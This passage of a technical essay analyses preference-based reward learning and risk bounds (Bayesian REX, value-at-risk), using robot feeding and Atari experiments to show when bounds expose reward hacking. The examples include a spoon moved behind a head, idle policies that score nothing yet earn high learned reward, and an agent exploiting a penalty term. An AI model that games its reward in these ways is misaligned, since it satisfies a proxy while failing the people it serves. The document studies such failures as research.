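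The feeding robot failed in a different way. Most trajectories brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward the signed distance instead of the absolute distance. An agent that follows this reward moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

A posterior over linear weights would not necessarily reveal this mistake. Suppose the only feature is the spoon's position x, which is negative in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. With a weight of length 1, the reward is either x or −x. If the better of two demonstrations has a feature sum of −20 and the worse one −50, then with β = 1 and a uniform prior the posterior odds in favour of x are about ten trillion to one. Nearly every posterior sample then gives a higher reward five centimetres behind the mouth than at the mouth. The true reward, −|x|, is not one of the two candidates,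 so the posterior is concentrated on a wrong reward.

Another experiment on the feeding task hid the inputs that describe the food. With all the relevant inputs, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 97.3% of the time. Without the food inputs, it succeeded only 4.0% of the time, because the robot brought the spoon near the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time even without the food inputs. An agent can therefore have all the information it needs to act well and still fail because its reward function lacks an input. This can also happen in Bayesian REX, because the agent sees the screen but its reward depends only on the 64 features.

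A reward network can also fail when its inputs contain the information it needs. The itch-scratching network received the tool's position, force and previous position, which together determine whether a scratch has taken place, but it could not learn the task until Tien and colleagues added an input indicating directly whether the robot had scratched. A linear reward is even less able to construct such a feature, so pre-training would have to supply it.

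Predicting preferences more accurately does not guarantee a better policy. In one comparison with noisy preferences, networks with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than networks that had trained on less data and reached 98.5%. Tien and colleagues tried penalising the agent for leaving the training data, but the agent exploited the penalty too and did even worse. Fifty rounds of collecting new preferences on the agent's own behaviour did not solve the problem either.

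The study does not show how common these failures are, because the researchers chose tasks that exhibit them. In HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends mostly on forward speed, the reward learned from the largest dataset ranked the policies correctly. All the experiments also used point estimates, so they do not show how often a posterior would have revealed the problem. A 2024 follow-up, *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, calls this kind of failure reward confusion.

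### Detecting a missing feature

If no candidate reward explains a person's behaviour well, the robot's features may be missing something the person cares about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm whose features include its distance to the table but not its distance to people. A person pushes the arm away because it is too close to her. The push also changes the arm's height, so the robot wrongly learns to stay closer to the table. The paper's method estimates how relevant each correction is to the features the robot has, and learns less from corrections that fit none of them. In tests with people, it reduced this unintended learning.

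A follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), identifies the main weakness of this approach, which is that a set of rewards may lack the right feature and still explain the data fairly well. The robot then mistakes the missing feature for slight noise. The more flexible the set of rewards, the more varied the data must be to reveal the problem. The method also cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

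This weakness is severe for Bayesian REX on Atari, which uses 64 weights and 12 demonstrations. If the 11 differences in feature sums are linearly independent, then for any ranking, even a random one, some weight vector reproduces it. So sampled rewards that agree with the ranking are almost no evidence that the features are right.

Even when a user knows that something is wrong, the robot could need either of two repairs. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a missing feature from one that exists but fails in new environments. The robot has to learn a missing feature, but it needs more varied training data for an existing one that fails. A robot that always added a feature would accumulate near-duplicates, which make spurious correlations more likely.

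Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that the demonstrator neglected. If someone shows a robot how to carry a cup and always keeps it upright, the cup's angle varies little between demonstrations. If the distance to a laptop varies widely, the person may not care about the laptop or may have been too busy to attend to it. The method compares each feature's variance with simulations in which an agent does or does not optimise that feature. The robot then says which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations.

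In a study with 12 people, demonstrations given after such an explanation raised the normalised reward by 0.021 on average. Without the explanation, new demonstrations lowered it by 0.018. The explanations always named the right feature, so the study tests whether asking helps but not whether the detection is accurate.

The same three researchers use this diagnosis to correct the posterior in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026). They discard what the demonstrations seemed to show about neglected features and flatten the distribution over those features' weights, which restores uncertainty that the original posterior had wrongly removed. In simulation, after five further preference questions, their method led to rewards 13.0% higher on average than the standard method. Any error in the diagnosis carries over into the new distribution.

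Both methods start from a list of named candidate features and can find a neglected feature only if it is on that list. They would also be hard to apply to Bayesian REX, because its 64 learned features have no names and a person giving a demonstration cannot choose to pay more attention to one of them.

### Larger visual encoders

Many robotics researchers now start from networks trained on far more images than 12 demonstrations contain. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) reports that modern vision encoders hold enough information to recover precise reward signals. However, its training targets were rewards computed by a formula, and finding the same information from a few rankings is harder. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes reusing the visual encoder of a robot's existing policy and comparing what the robot sees with the end points of successful demonstrations.

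*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) comes closer to Bayesian REX. Its reward model builds on Qwen 3.5 VL, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers freeze the part that processes images, train the rest on preferences, and use one linear layer to produce a score for each time step. They keep the version with the highest validation accuracy, although Tien and colleagues found that validation accuracy is a poor predictor of how well the resulting policy performs.

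A pre-trained encoder doesn't always help. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), an image-based version of the preference-learning method PEBBLE still performed poorly with one, especially on a task in which a robot sweeps an object into a hole. The encoder's training objective can also be a problem. According to *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), methods that learn visual rewards from video demonstrations mostly train their encoders to predict the number of frames between a state and a goal. This objective is close to the temporal distance task in Bayesian REX, and it too treats the passage of time as progress.

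A larger encoder would be less likely to miss a relevant feature, but the rankings would have to determine more weights. With 768 features, 12 demonstrations would leave at least 757 directions in weight space unconstrained, instead of 53. Some of the previously hidden error would then appear as disagreement between samples, which a user could see. The size of that disagreement would depend mostly on the prior, and with the encoder frozen, the samples would still not reflect uncertainty about the encoder itself.

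## From a posterior to a bound on a policy

A user with thousands of sampled rewards wants to know how badly a particular policy might do under the true reward, which nobody has observed. Brown and colleagues call this problem high-confidence policy evaluation for imitation learning. It starts from the demonstrations D, an evaluation policy π from any source, and a statistic g(π, R) that measures how well π does under a reward R. The task is to compute a lower bound ĝ(π, D) such that

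Pr(g(π, R\*) ≥ ĝ(π, D)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where R\* is the true reward and δ is the accepted chance of error, usually 0.05. An absurdly low bound would always satisfy this condition, so a useful bound also has to be tight, meaning close to the true value.

### The worst case over all rewards

Brown and Niekum bound policy loss instead of return, so they need an upper bound. Their simplest bound doesn't use a posterior. If the demonstrator is optimal and has feature counts Φ\*, a policy with counts Φ has a loss of w · (Φ\* − Φ), where w is the vector of reward weights. When the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, the loss is at most the largest absolute difference in any single feature's counts, because the worst case puts all the weight on that feature. If the counts differ by 2, −5 and 1, the bound is 5, while Abbeel and Ng's earlier bound, the length of the difference vector, is about 5.5.

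This worst-case bound requires an optimal demonstrator and an accurate estimate of Φ\*, which can take many demonstrations. It also tends to be loose, because the worst reward may be extremely unlikely given the demonstrations.

### Policy loss under sampled rewards

Brown and Niekum's main method considers only rewards that are reasonably probable given the demonstrations:

1. Draw N rewards from the posterior with Bayesian IRL.
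2. For each reward, compute the best possible expected return and subtract the expected return of π. This gives N losses.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the kth smallest loss, where k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉.

The brackets mean rounding up, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The method aims to bound the policy's α-Value at Risk (VaR), a term borrowed from finance. Here it means the loss that the policy does not exceed with posterior probability α.

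With N = 1,000 and α = 0.95, the 950th smallest loss would be below the true quantile about half the time, so the bound uses a larger one. Each sampled loss has a 95% chance of falling below the true quantile, so the number that do has a binomial distribution with mean 950 and standard deviation 6.9. Adding 1.645 standard deviations to the mean, for 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), gives k = 961. This confidence level accounts only for the error from having a finite number of samples, while α sets how much of the posterior the bound takes into account.

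The formula is off by one place. The kth smallest loss is above the quantile if at most k − 1 samples fall below the quantile, but Brown and Niekum sum the probabilities up to k. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) derives the exact binomial formula, under which the 961st loss bounds the quantile with about 94% confidence and the 962nd with about 96%. The error is harmless with this many samples, but the margin itself matters more at higher percentiles. Brown and Niekum's gridworld runs kept about 495 samples each, so their bound on the 99th percentile was the second-largest loss in the sample.

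### Accuracy and tightness in small tasks

Brown and Niekum tested the bounds on 200 random gridworlds with 81 squares and eight types of terrain. The agent slipped sideways 30% of the time. They counted a bound as accurate if it was at least as high as the true loss. In one test, the evaluation policy came from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, so they could compare their bounds with one that Syed and Schapire had derived for that algorithm in 2008. The table gives the average error of each bound.

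| Demonstrations | 0.95-VaR bound | 0.99-VaR bound | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 47.53 |
| Average accuracy | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Since no policy can lose more than 20 here, Syed and Schapire's bound is uninformative with so few demonstrations. It would require 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94, which the 0.95-VaR bound achieved with one.

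The VaR bounds were also accurate for poor policies, given enough demonstrations. Brown and Niekum changed an optimal policy's action in up to 64 of the 81 squares. With nine demonstrations, the bounds' accuracy stayed above 95%. With one demonstration, only the 0.99-VaR bound kept its accuracy as the policy got worse.

A wrong value for the confidence parameter β harmed the bounds more. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, the bounds were accurate and fairly tight for β above 1 and up to 10. With β = 50, they often fell below the true loss, because the method treated the demonstrator's mistakes as deliberate choices.

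The second task was driving on a simulated motorway. In the single 100-step demonstration, the demonstrator avoided collisions and changed lanes at random. All three evaluation policies stayed on the road. One drove safely but preferred the right lane, another ignored other cars, and the third tried to hit them.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 0.95-VaR bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
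| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranked the safe driver last because that driver's use of lanes differed most from the demonstration. Collisions occur less often than lane positions, so they had less effect on the largest difference in feature counts. The VaR bound ranked the policies correctly. Bayesian IRL could use each recorded decision to learn that the demonstrator avoided cars. The task had no true reward function, so it tested the ranking but not the accuracy of the bounds.

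### Normalised loss as a stopping rule

A loss of 0.85 is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the reward weights. Trinh and colleagues therefore divide the loss by the gap between the best policy and a random one:

normalised loss = (V\* − V^π) / (V\* − V^random),

where each V is an expected return under the same reward. The best policy scores 0 and the random one scores 1. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change the ratio. Nor does adding a constant at every step of a task that never ends.

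In the method of Trinh and colleagues, a robot stops asking for demonstrations once the bound on its normalised loss falls below a threshold the user chooses. In gridworlds with 25 squares and four features, the bounds came close to zero after five or six demonstrations and were almost always correct. Abbeel and Ng's formula requires 64,963 demonstrations to guarantee even a normalised loss of 0.5.

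The most dangerous error is stopping while the true loss is still above the threshold. In simulation, the rate of this error stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Eleven people then taught tasks in a gridworld and a driving simulator, with a threshold of 0.3. About 14% of their gridworld demonstrations and 8% of their driving demonstrations were suboptimal. The robot stopped after seeing demonstrations in 22% and 25% of the states, less than either of two simpler stopping rules needed. The participants rated its policies 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5, which was not significantly higher than their ratings for the other rules. The ratings show that people were satisfied but don't measure how often the bound held.

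*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses Brown and Niekum's bound for a related purpose, to choose which demonstrations a robot should request.

### Bounding the return instead

Policy loss requires the best possible return under every sampled reward. In Bayesian IRL, this adds little work because the sampler has already solved the task to compute each likelihood. Bayesian REX never solves it. If finding a good policy for each of its 9,750 Atari rewards took 10 hours, computing all the losses would take about 11 years on one graphics processor. Brown and colleagues therefore bound the return of the evaluation policy:

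1. Run the policy for 100 episodes and average the feature sums to estimate its feature counts Φ.
2. Put the N sampled weight vectors into a matrix W, one per row, and compute WΦ. This gives the policy's expected return under every sampled reward.
3. Sort the returns and report the 5th percentile, called the 0.05-VaR.

The second step takes 9,750 × 64 = 624,000 multiplications, far fewer than it takes to pass a single game state through the feature network. Unlike Brown and Niekum's formula, this procedure adds no margin for sampling error.

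The toy game from the discussion of Bayesian REX has four candidate rewards, which give different weights to enemies hit and minutes survived. Suppose one policy plays the game and averages 4 hits and 4 minutes, so Φ = (4, 4). Another stays idle and survives for 20 minutes without hitting anything, so Φ = (0, 20).

| Weights (hits, survival) | Posterior | Return of the playing policy | Return of the idle policy |
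|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.37 | 5.6 | 16 |
| (0, 1) | 0.33 | 4 | 20 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.05 | 0.8 | −12 |
| Mean | | 4.4 | 11.8 |
| 0.05-VaR | | 0.8 | −12 |

The idle policy has a much higher mean return but a much lower bound. Both bounds come from the fourth candidate, whose posterior probability before rounding is about 5.3%, just enough to include the 5th percentile. The prior that Brown and colleagues used for Atari excludes this candidate, so using that prior here would raise the idle policy's bound from −12 to 0.

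The bound also doesn't depend on how bad the returns below the 5th percentile are. A reward with a posterior probability of 4% could give a policy a return of −1,000 without affecting its 0.05-VaR. Conditional value at risk averages over the tail, so it would include that return, and Brown and Niekum note that their framework can use this measure instead.

### What a bound on return leaves out

A bound on return doesn't show whether a much better policy exists, and it can rank policies differently from a bound on loss. Suppose the playing and idle policies are the only two available, so the better one is optimal under each reward. The playing policy's 95th-percentile loss is 16, which is how much worse it does than idling if the true reward is for survival alone. The idle policy's is 12.8, which is how much worse it does than playing if the true reward penalises survival. A bound on loss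 therefore favours idling.

The posterior probability that the idle policy has the higher return is about 70%. The 0.05-VaR still ranks the playing policy higher because it depends only on how low the return might be, not on missed gains. That suits someone worried about reward hacking, but using the 0.05-VaR is a decision about which kind of mistake matters more, as well as a way to save computation.

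Comparing the policy with a known baseline is a compromise. The difference in return between the two policies is w · (Φ_π − Φ_baseline), so its 5th percentile takes just as little computation and doesn't require an optimal policy. Trinh and colleagues test a version that divides this difference by the baseline's return to give a percentage improvement. The percentage is easy to read but depends on where the reward's zero lies. An increase in return from 1 to 2 is a 100% improvement, but adding 10 to both returns reduces it to 9%.

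### A credible bound is not a coverage guarantee

In the formal problem statement, the bound holds with probability 1 − δ, which can mean two things. On the Bayesian reading, the demonstrations are fixed and the true reward is uncertain, so a 95% credible bound holds for rewards that make up 95% of the posterior probability. On the frequentist reading, the true reward is fixed and the data vary, so a bound with 95% coverage holds in at least 95% of repeated experiments, whatever the true reward is. Bayesian REX computes a credible bound, which doesn't guarantee coverage for every true reward.

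Raising β from 1 to 1.1 in the toy game shows the difference. The fourth candidate's posterior probability drops to 4.8%, so the 5th percentile no longer falls on it, and the idle policy's bound rises from −12 to 0. If the fourth candidate is the true reward and someone repeats the three comparisons many times, making errors exactly as the model assumes, they will produce the original ranking about 9.7% of the time. Each time, the bound will be 0 while the idle policy's true return is −12. The bound therefore fails nearly twice as often as the nominal 5%, even though every assumption of the model is correct.

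If all four candidates are equally common, the bound fails for this policy about 2.4% of the time on average, because it never fails when one of the other three is true. Bayes' rule guarantees an average failure rate of at most 5% when the true rewards come from the prior and the data come from the assumed model.

Brown and Niekum's gridworld tests came close to meeting these conditions. They drew the true weights uniformly from the set covered by their uniform prior, and most of their demonstrators were optimal or nearly so. The high accuracy is good evidence that the sampler and the formula work, but little evidence that the bound is accurate for rewards that are unusual under the prior. A real user has one task with one true reward, which may be unusual.

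### Correlated samples

The order-statistic formula assumes independent samples, but MCMC samples are correlated. Brown and Niekum kept only every 20th sample, as did Brown and colleagues. This reduces the correlation but may not remove it.

Doss, Flegal and colleagues (2012), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles*, show how to measure the resulting error. With n samples, the standard error of an estimated quantile is approximately

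σ / (f√n),

where f is the probability density at the quantile. The quantity σ² is the variance of an indicator that equals 1 when a sample falls below the quantile, plus twice its covariances with the same indicator at every later step. Positive correlation therefore increases the error. So does a low density, which is why a percentile in a thin tail is harder to estimate than a median. One way to estimate σ is to cut the chain into long batches and compare the share of samples below the quantile in each.

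Doss and colleagues tested an easy case, estimating the median of a bell-shaped distribution with fairly heavy tails. Of 500 chains with 500 samples each, 12% gave estimates more than 0.1 away from the true median. With 1,000 samples per chain, 1.8% were that far off, and with 4,700 none were.

For Bayesian REX, the 5th percentile of 9,750 samples is the 488th lowest return. If the samples were independent, a 95% lower confidence limit for that percentile would be about the 452nd lowest, which is a small correction. But the rough calculation earlier put the effective number of samples as low as 77. With 77 independent samples, only the lowest return would be low enough to serve as that limit. Brown and colleagues don't report an error estimate for their bounds, although computing one would take little work. Even a good estimate from one chain would not reveal a group of plausible rewards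 that the chain had never reached.

### Sixty-six pairs from one ranking

Bayesian REX also treats the 66 comparisons from a ranking of 12 demonstrations as independent evidence. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) obtains independent comparisons from a ranking by using each item in only one pair. For 12 demonstrations, that gives six pairs.

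The Plackett-Luce model avoids the problem by modeling the whole ranking. It treats the ranker as choosing the best item from the full set, then the best of the rest, and so on, with each choice following a softmax. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) explains that any pair from such a ranking follows the Bradley-Terry model, so splitting the ranking into pairs loses only the dependence between them. In the toy game, replacing the three comparisons with the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking raises the fourth candidate's posterior from 5.3% to 7.6%.

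A composite likelihood is a product of valid likelihoods for overlapping parts of the data. *Bayesian Inference from Composite Likelihoods, with an Application to Spatial Extremes* (Cooley, Davison and Ribatet, 2009) tested one on simulated measurements from 20 locations. Treating the 190 pairs of locations as independent used every measurement 19 times and made the posterior much too narrow. With more data, the posterior's peak still approaches that of the correct posterior. If the same holds for rankings, the narrowing would distort the mean reward less than the 5th percentile, which depends directly on the posterior's width.

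The simplest correction multiplies the log-likelihood by a constant below 1. In an example with a pairwise likelihood, *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (2015) needed a constant of just 0.015. Cooley and colleagues derive a constant for their setting,

k = p / Σλᵢ,

where p is the number of parameters and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of H⁻¹J. The matrix H is the average curvature of the composite log-likelihood and J is the variance of its slope. For a correct likelihood the two matrices are equal, so k = 1.

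This correction is hard to apply to the Atari experiments. Cooley and colleagues could estimate J from 50 independent repetitions of their measurements, but each game has only one ranking. A user could simulate more rankings. However, H also has no inverse in the directions that the 12 demonstrations leave undetermined, so the correction would have to be limited to the directions that the ranking constrains.

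*Adjusted composite likelihood for robust Bayesian meta-analysis* (2021) notes that ignoring dependence can make a posterior overconfident or overcautious, depending partly on the sign of the correlations. The Atari model also allows for mistakes in the rankings, though they contained none. The size and direction of the net error in the Atari bounds are therefore unknown.

### A wrong model of preferences

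Experiments by Knox and colleagues suggest that people don't judge recordings by their summed rewards. If so, the bound may be wrong however well the sampler works. Under the wrong model, more labels can make this problem worse, because the posterior narrows around a reward that fits the labels for the wrong reason. The 5th percentile then moves closer to the mean, and the bound looks more certain.

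The gridworld tests with noisy demonstrations suggest that random mistakes are less harmful if β allows for them. A shared misunderstanding is harder to handle. If everyone who ranks Beam Rider games believes that the aim is to survive for a long time, their labels will agree, and nothing in the posterior will indicate a problem. Brown and colleagues list accurate preferences as a condition of their bounds.

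### Units, and running the policy first

The 0.05-VaR is in units of the learned reward, not game points. Brown and colleagues fix the length of w at 1, but the scale of the features depends on how the network happened to train. Doubling every feature would double every bound without changing the game, so a user can't decide in advance that a bound of 20 is safe. A bound can be compared only with other bounds from the same posterior, such as the bound of a policy whose quality is already known, and not with bounds from different games or separately trained networks.

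The bound also depends on an estimate of Φ, and the procedure doesn't account for error in that estimate. If a policy's episode returns have a standard deviation of 20 under some reward, their average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 2. Rare failures are a bigger concern, because a failure that happens once in 200 episodes has about a 61% chance of never appearing in 100. Even with a perfect estimate of Φ, a policy can have a high bound and still occasionally fail badly, because Φ averages over episodes and the percentile is taken only over reward functions.

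Estimating Φ in this way also means running the policy before knowing whether it is safe. This is harmless in an Atari emulator, but the hospital robot in Brown and Niekum's example would have to lift patients 100 times before anyone knew whether it could do so safely. A simulator would avoid this danger if it reproduced the situations in which the robot fails. The hospital could also try to estimate Φ from recordings of other policies, but those recordings would have to cover what the new policy does.

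## Do the bounds rank policies and expose reward hacking?

Researchers can check the bounds on Atari games because the emulator records a true score that is not given to the reward learner. Brown and colleagues took policies with known true scores and computed the 0.05-VaR of each, which is the 5th percentile of the policy's expected return over the sampled rewards. A good bound should be higher for better policies and low for a policy that collects reward without playing.

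In each of five games, the researchers trained an agent on the true score and saved four checkpoints, A to D, from worst to best. In four of the games, the checkpoints came after 25, 325, 800 and 1,450 training updates. The Enduro agent scored nothing until much later, so its checkpoints came from updates 3,125 to 4,875. The fifth policy was the no-op policy, a natural test for reward hacking because it survives for a very long time in some games.

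For three games, the published results also include agents trained on the mean or MAP reward. The table lists these as the mean agent and the MAP agent. Steps are the average episode length.

| Game | Policy | True score | Mean return | 0.05-VaR | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | A | 480.6 | 17.1 | 7.9 | 1,372.6 |
| | B | 703.4 | 22.7 | 11.9 | 1,412.8 |
| | C | 1,828.5 | 45.5 | 24.9 | 2,389.9 |
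| | D | 2,586.7 | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,965.0 |
| | No-op | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 99,994.0 |
| Breakout | A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 202.7 |
| | B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 608.4 |
| | C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 849.3 |
| | D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 1,020.8 |
| | MAP agent | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 8,780.0 |
| | No-op | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | 7,000.0 |
| Enduro | A | 7.3 | 324.7 | 48.2 | 3,322.4 |
| | B | 26.0 | 328.9 | 52.0 | 3,322.4 |
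| | C | 145.0 | 424.5 | 135.8 | 3,389.0 |
| | D | 199.8 | 526.2 | 192.9 | 3,888.2 |
| | Mean agent | 496.7 | 1,206.9 | 547.5 | 7,249.4 |
| | MAP agent | 133.6 | 395.2 | 113.3 | 3,355.7 |
| | No-op | 0 | 245.9 | −31.7 | 3,322.0 |
| Seaquest | A | 338.6 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 1,077.8 |
| | B | 827.2 | 53.6 | 24.1 | 2,214.1 |
| | C | 872.2 | 56.0 | 25.4 | 2,248.5 |
| | D | 887.6 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 2,264.5 |
| | No-op | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 99,994.0 |
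| Space Invaders | A | 195.3 | 45.1 | 20.6 | 550.1 |
| | B | 436.0 | 108.9 | 48.7 | 725.7 |
| | C | 575.2 | 148.7 | 63.6 | 870.6 |
| | D | 598.2 | 150.5 | 63.8 | 848.2 |
| | Mean agent | 1,143.7 | 417.4 | 171.7 | 1,885.7 |
| | MAP agent | 928.0 | 360.2 | 145.0 | 1,629.5 |
| | No-op | 0 | 18.8 | 3.8 | 504.0 |

### Ordering the checkpoints

The four checkpoints in each game form six pairs, so the five games provide 30 comparisons. The better checkpoint has the higher bound in 29 of them. The exception is C and D in Seaquest, whose true scores differ by less than 2% and whose bounds differ by 0.1. The order also holds for checkpoints that outscore the demonstrations. In Beam Rider, for example, D scores almost twice as much as the best demonstration.

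This test is easy, though, because D scores 2.6 to 27 times as much as A, depending on the game. The checkpoints also come from the same kind of training that produced the demonstrations, so they probably play in a similar style. The mean return orders the same 29 pairs correctly, so a user who kept only the average reward would have ranked the checkpoints equally well.

### Five idle players

In Beam Rider, the bound exposes the hack, since the no-op policy's bound is by far the lowest of the five. That policy lasts so long because, once an idle player's ship has been hit, the game sends no more enemies until the player moves.

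The no-op policy in Seaquest lasts just as long, but its bound is 33 times the highest bound of any checkpoint. Someone who chose a policy by its bound would pick the no-op policy, the only one that scores zero. The only sign of a problem would be that its bound is implausibly high.

In Breakout, the no-op policy never releases the ball. Brown and colleagues describe it as high-risk, and its bound of 1.0 is low compared with its mean return of 41.2. But that bound is slightly higher than A's, although A scores about two points and the no-op policy scores none. The MAP agent has the alarming bound, but it scores 401, almost ten times as much as D.

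The best Breakout demonstration scored 32, and no demonstration showed a player hitting the top layers of bricks. Brown and colleagues suggest that this explains the MAP agent's low bound, because the rankings leave open the possibility that the player should hit only the lower bricks, and the MAP agent does badly under such a reward.

Bajgar and colleagues found a similar pattern in gridworlds. The policy that was optimal under the true reward did poorly under the posterior, especially in the worst 10% of cases. They used ValueWalk samples as the reference posterior, so a crude approximation of the posterior probably doesn't explain the result. With little data, a cautious estimate gives a low value to excellent behaviour that the demonstrations don't support.

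In Enduro and Space Invaders, the no-op policy ranks below every checkpoint on both mean return and the bound, so it doesn't hack the learned reward. The idle car drifts along the track and loses the race, and the idle ship gets shot early. Of the five no-op policies, three had a higher mean return than any checkpoint, and the bound clearly exposed one of those three.

The next table compares two rules for choosing among the tested policies, with each policy's true score in brackets.

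| Game | Highest mean return | Highest bound | Best policy tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | No-op (0) | D (2,587) | D (2,587) |
| Breakout | MAP agent (401) | D (41) | MAP agent (401) |
| Enduro | Mean agent (497) | Mean agent (497) | Mean agent (497) |
| Seaquest | No-op (0) | No-op (0) | D (888) |
| Space Invaders | Mean agent (1,144) | Mean agent (1,144) | Mean agent (1,144) |

Each rule finds the best policy in three games. Compared with choosing by mean return, choosing by the bound avoids a complete failure in Beam Rider but loses 90% of the achievable score in Breakout. This tradeoff suits someone who fears disasters much more than missed gains, but there is only one example of each.

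### Why one long hack fails and another passes

Brown and colleagues don't explain why the bound works in Beam Rider but not in Seaquest. A rough calculation, which is not theirs, suggests an answer. Suppose that a policy's return has an approximately normal distribution over the sampled rewards, so that its 5th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. If an episode lasts T steps, and the return per step has mean m and standard deviation s over the samples, then

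0.05-VaR ≈ T(m − 1.645s).

Both parts grow in proportion to T. An idle player sees much the same screen throughout, so doubling the length of the episode roughly doubles the return under every sampled reward. As the episode gets longer, the bound rises from zero if m is more than 1.645 times s and falls below zero if m is less. The bound of a very long hack therefore tends to be either far above or far below those of ordinary policies.

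The published means and bounds imply a standard deviation for each policy. The last column shows the share of sampled rewards that would give the policy a negative return, given that standard deviation.

| Policy | Mean | Implied standard deviation | Mean ÷ standard deviation | Negative returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, no-op | 102.5 | 1,009 | 0.10 | 46% |
| Breakout, MAP agent | 98.2 | 285 | 0.34 | 36% |
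| Enduro, no-op | 245.9 | 169 | 1.46 | 7% |
| Breakout, no-op | 41.2 | 24 | 1.69 | 4.6% |
| Space Invaders, no-op | 18.8 | 9 | 2.06 | 2% |
| Seaquest, no-op | 2,471.6 | 990 | 2.50 | 0.6% |

In Beam Rider, about half of the sampled rewards favour doing nothing and half penalise it, and the long episode magnifies this difference into an enormous spread in returns. In Seaquest, nearly all of them favour it. The bounds expose a long hack only if enough of the sampled rewards penalise it, and the demonstrations provide no evidence for such rewards if survival and good play always went together. The prior on the worst demonstration may also contribute, because it makes rewards that penalise survival less likely.

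Disagreement also doesn't distinguish a hack from unfamiliar good play. The MAP agent in Breakout is the best player in the test, yet its ratio is almost as low as that of the no-op policy in Beam Rider. A very low bound means the demonstrations give little evidence about the policy's behaviour, so someone still has to watch the policy to find out whether it is good.

The calculation also shows that the Breakout result is fragile. The no-op policy ran for only 7,000 steps there, but for 99,994 in other tests in the same paper. Because its screen hardly changes, the longer run would multiply its bound by about 14, from 1.0 to about 14.3, which is higher than the bound of any checkpoint. The gap of 0.5 between the no-op policy and A is also too small to interpret. The no-op policy's 5th percentile would have a standard error of about 0.5 even if all 9,750 samples were independent, and they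 are correlated.

The Beam Rider result is more reliable because, if almost half of the samples give a negative return, the 5th percentile will be far below zero even when the chain contains few independent samples.

### How much of the ranking is episode length?

Better players usually survive longer, so a learned reward could rank the policies correctly just by rewarding survival. The results table contains 77 pairs of policies from the same game. The bound orders 66 of them correctly, and the mean return orders 64. Episode length alone orders 63 correctly, with one tie, although two of those 63 depend on a difference of less than half a step. The bound therefore ranks these policies only slightly better than episode length does, and its advantage comes mainly from the no-op policies in Beam Rider and Breakout.

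The learned rewards in Space Invaders and Beam Rider still clearly reflect something about good play besides its length. In Space Invaders, the average reward per step (mean return divided by number of steps) rises from 0.082 for A to 0.177 for D and 0.221 for the mean agent, and is only 0.037 for the no-op policy. In Beam Rider, it rises from 0.012 for A to 0.019 for D, far above the no-op policy's figure.

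In Seaquest, the four checkpoints earn an average learned reward of 0.0225 to 0.0249 per step over a whole episode, and the no-op policy earns 0.0247, about as much as the best player. The agent trained on this reward nevertheless scored 735 in one set of episodes and 722 in another, where it lasted about 2,200 steps. It evidently didn't discover how much it could earn by doing nothing. The agent that Brown and colleagues trained on survival alone scored only 1 in the same game, so training can lead to such passive play. One agent playing properly is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is safe to optimise.

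### Players who survive without scoring

In a second set of tests, one of the researchers played the games in deliberately different ways. Brown and colleagues computed a bound for each recording, then repeated the calculation for Space Invaders using only the first 600 steps. The true scores are for the full recordings.

| Behaviour in Space Invaders | True score | Steps | Bound, full game | Bound, first 600 steps |
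|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 515 | 1,225 | 89.2 | 22.8 |
| Shoots only two columns of aliens | 315 | 728 | 25.9 | 15.0 |
| Fires rapidly without dodging | 210 | 638 | 18.6 | 17.1 |
| Shoots its own shelters | 80 | 712 | 20.6 | 13.3 |
| Keeps moving and never shoots | 0 | 722 | 19.8 | 11.9 |
| Hides behind a shelter | 0 | 938 | 39.0 | 13.8 |
| Fires but tries to miss | 0 | 867 | 29.9 | 11.3 |
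| Seeks enemy fire | 0 | 266 | −13.2 | not tested |

In full games, the player who hides has a higher bound than the player who scores 315. The eight bounds are in the same order as the episode lengths, except for one reversed neighbouring pair. When each player gets 600 steps, the three highest-scoring players have the three highest bounds. The posterior can therefore assign reward to shooting aliens, but in full games the reward for surviving outweighs it.

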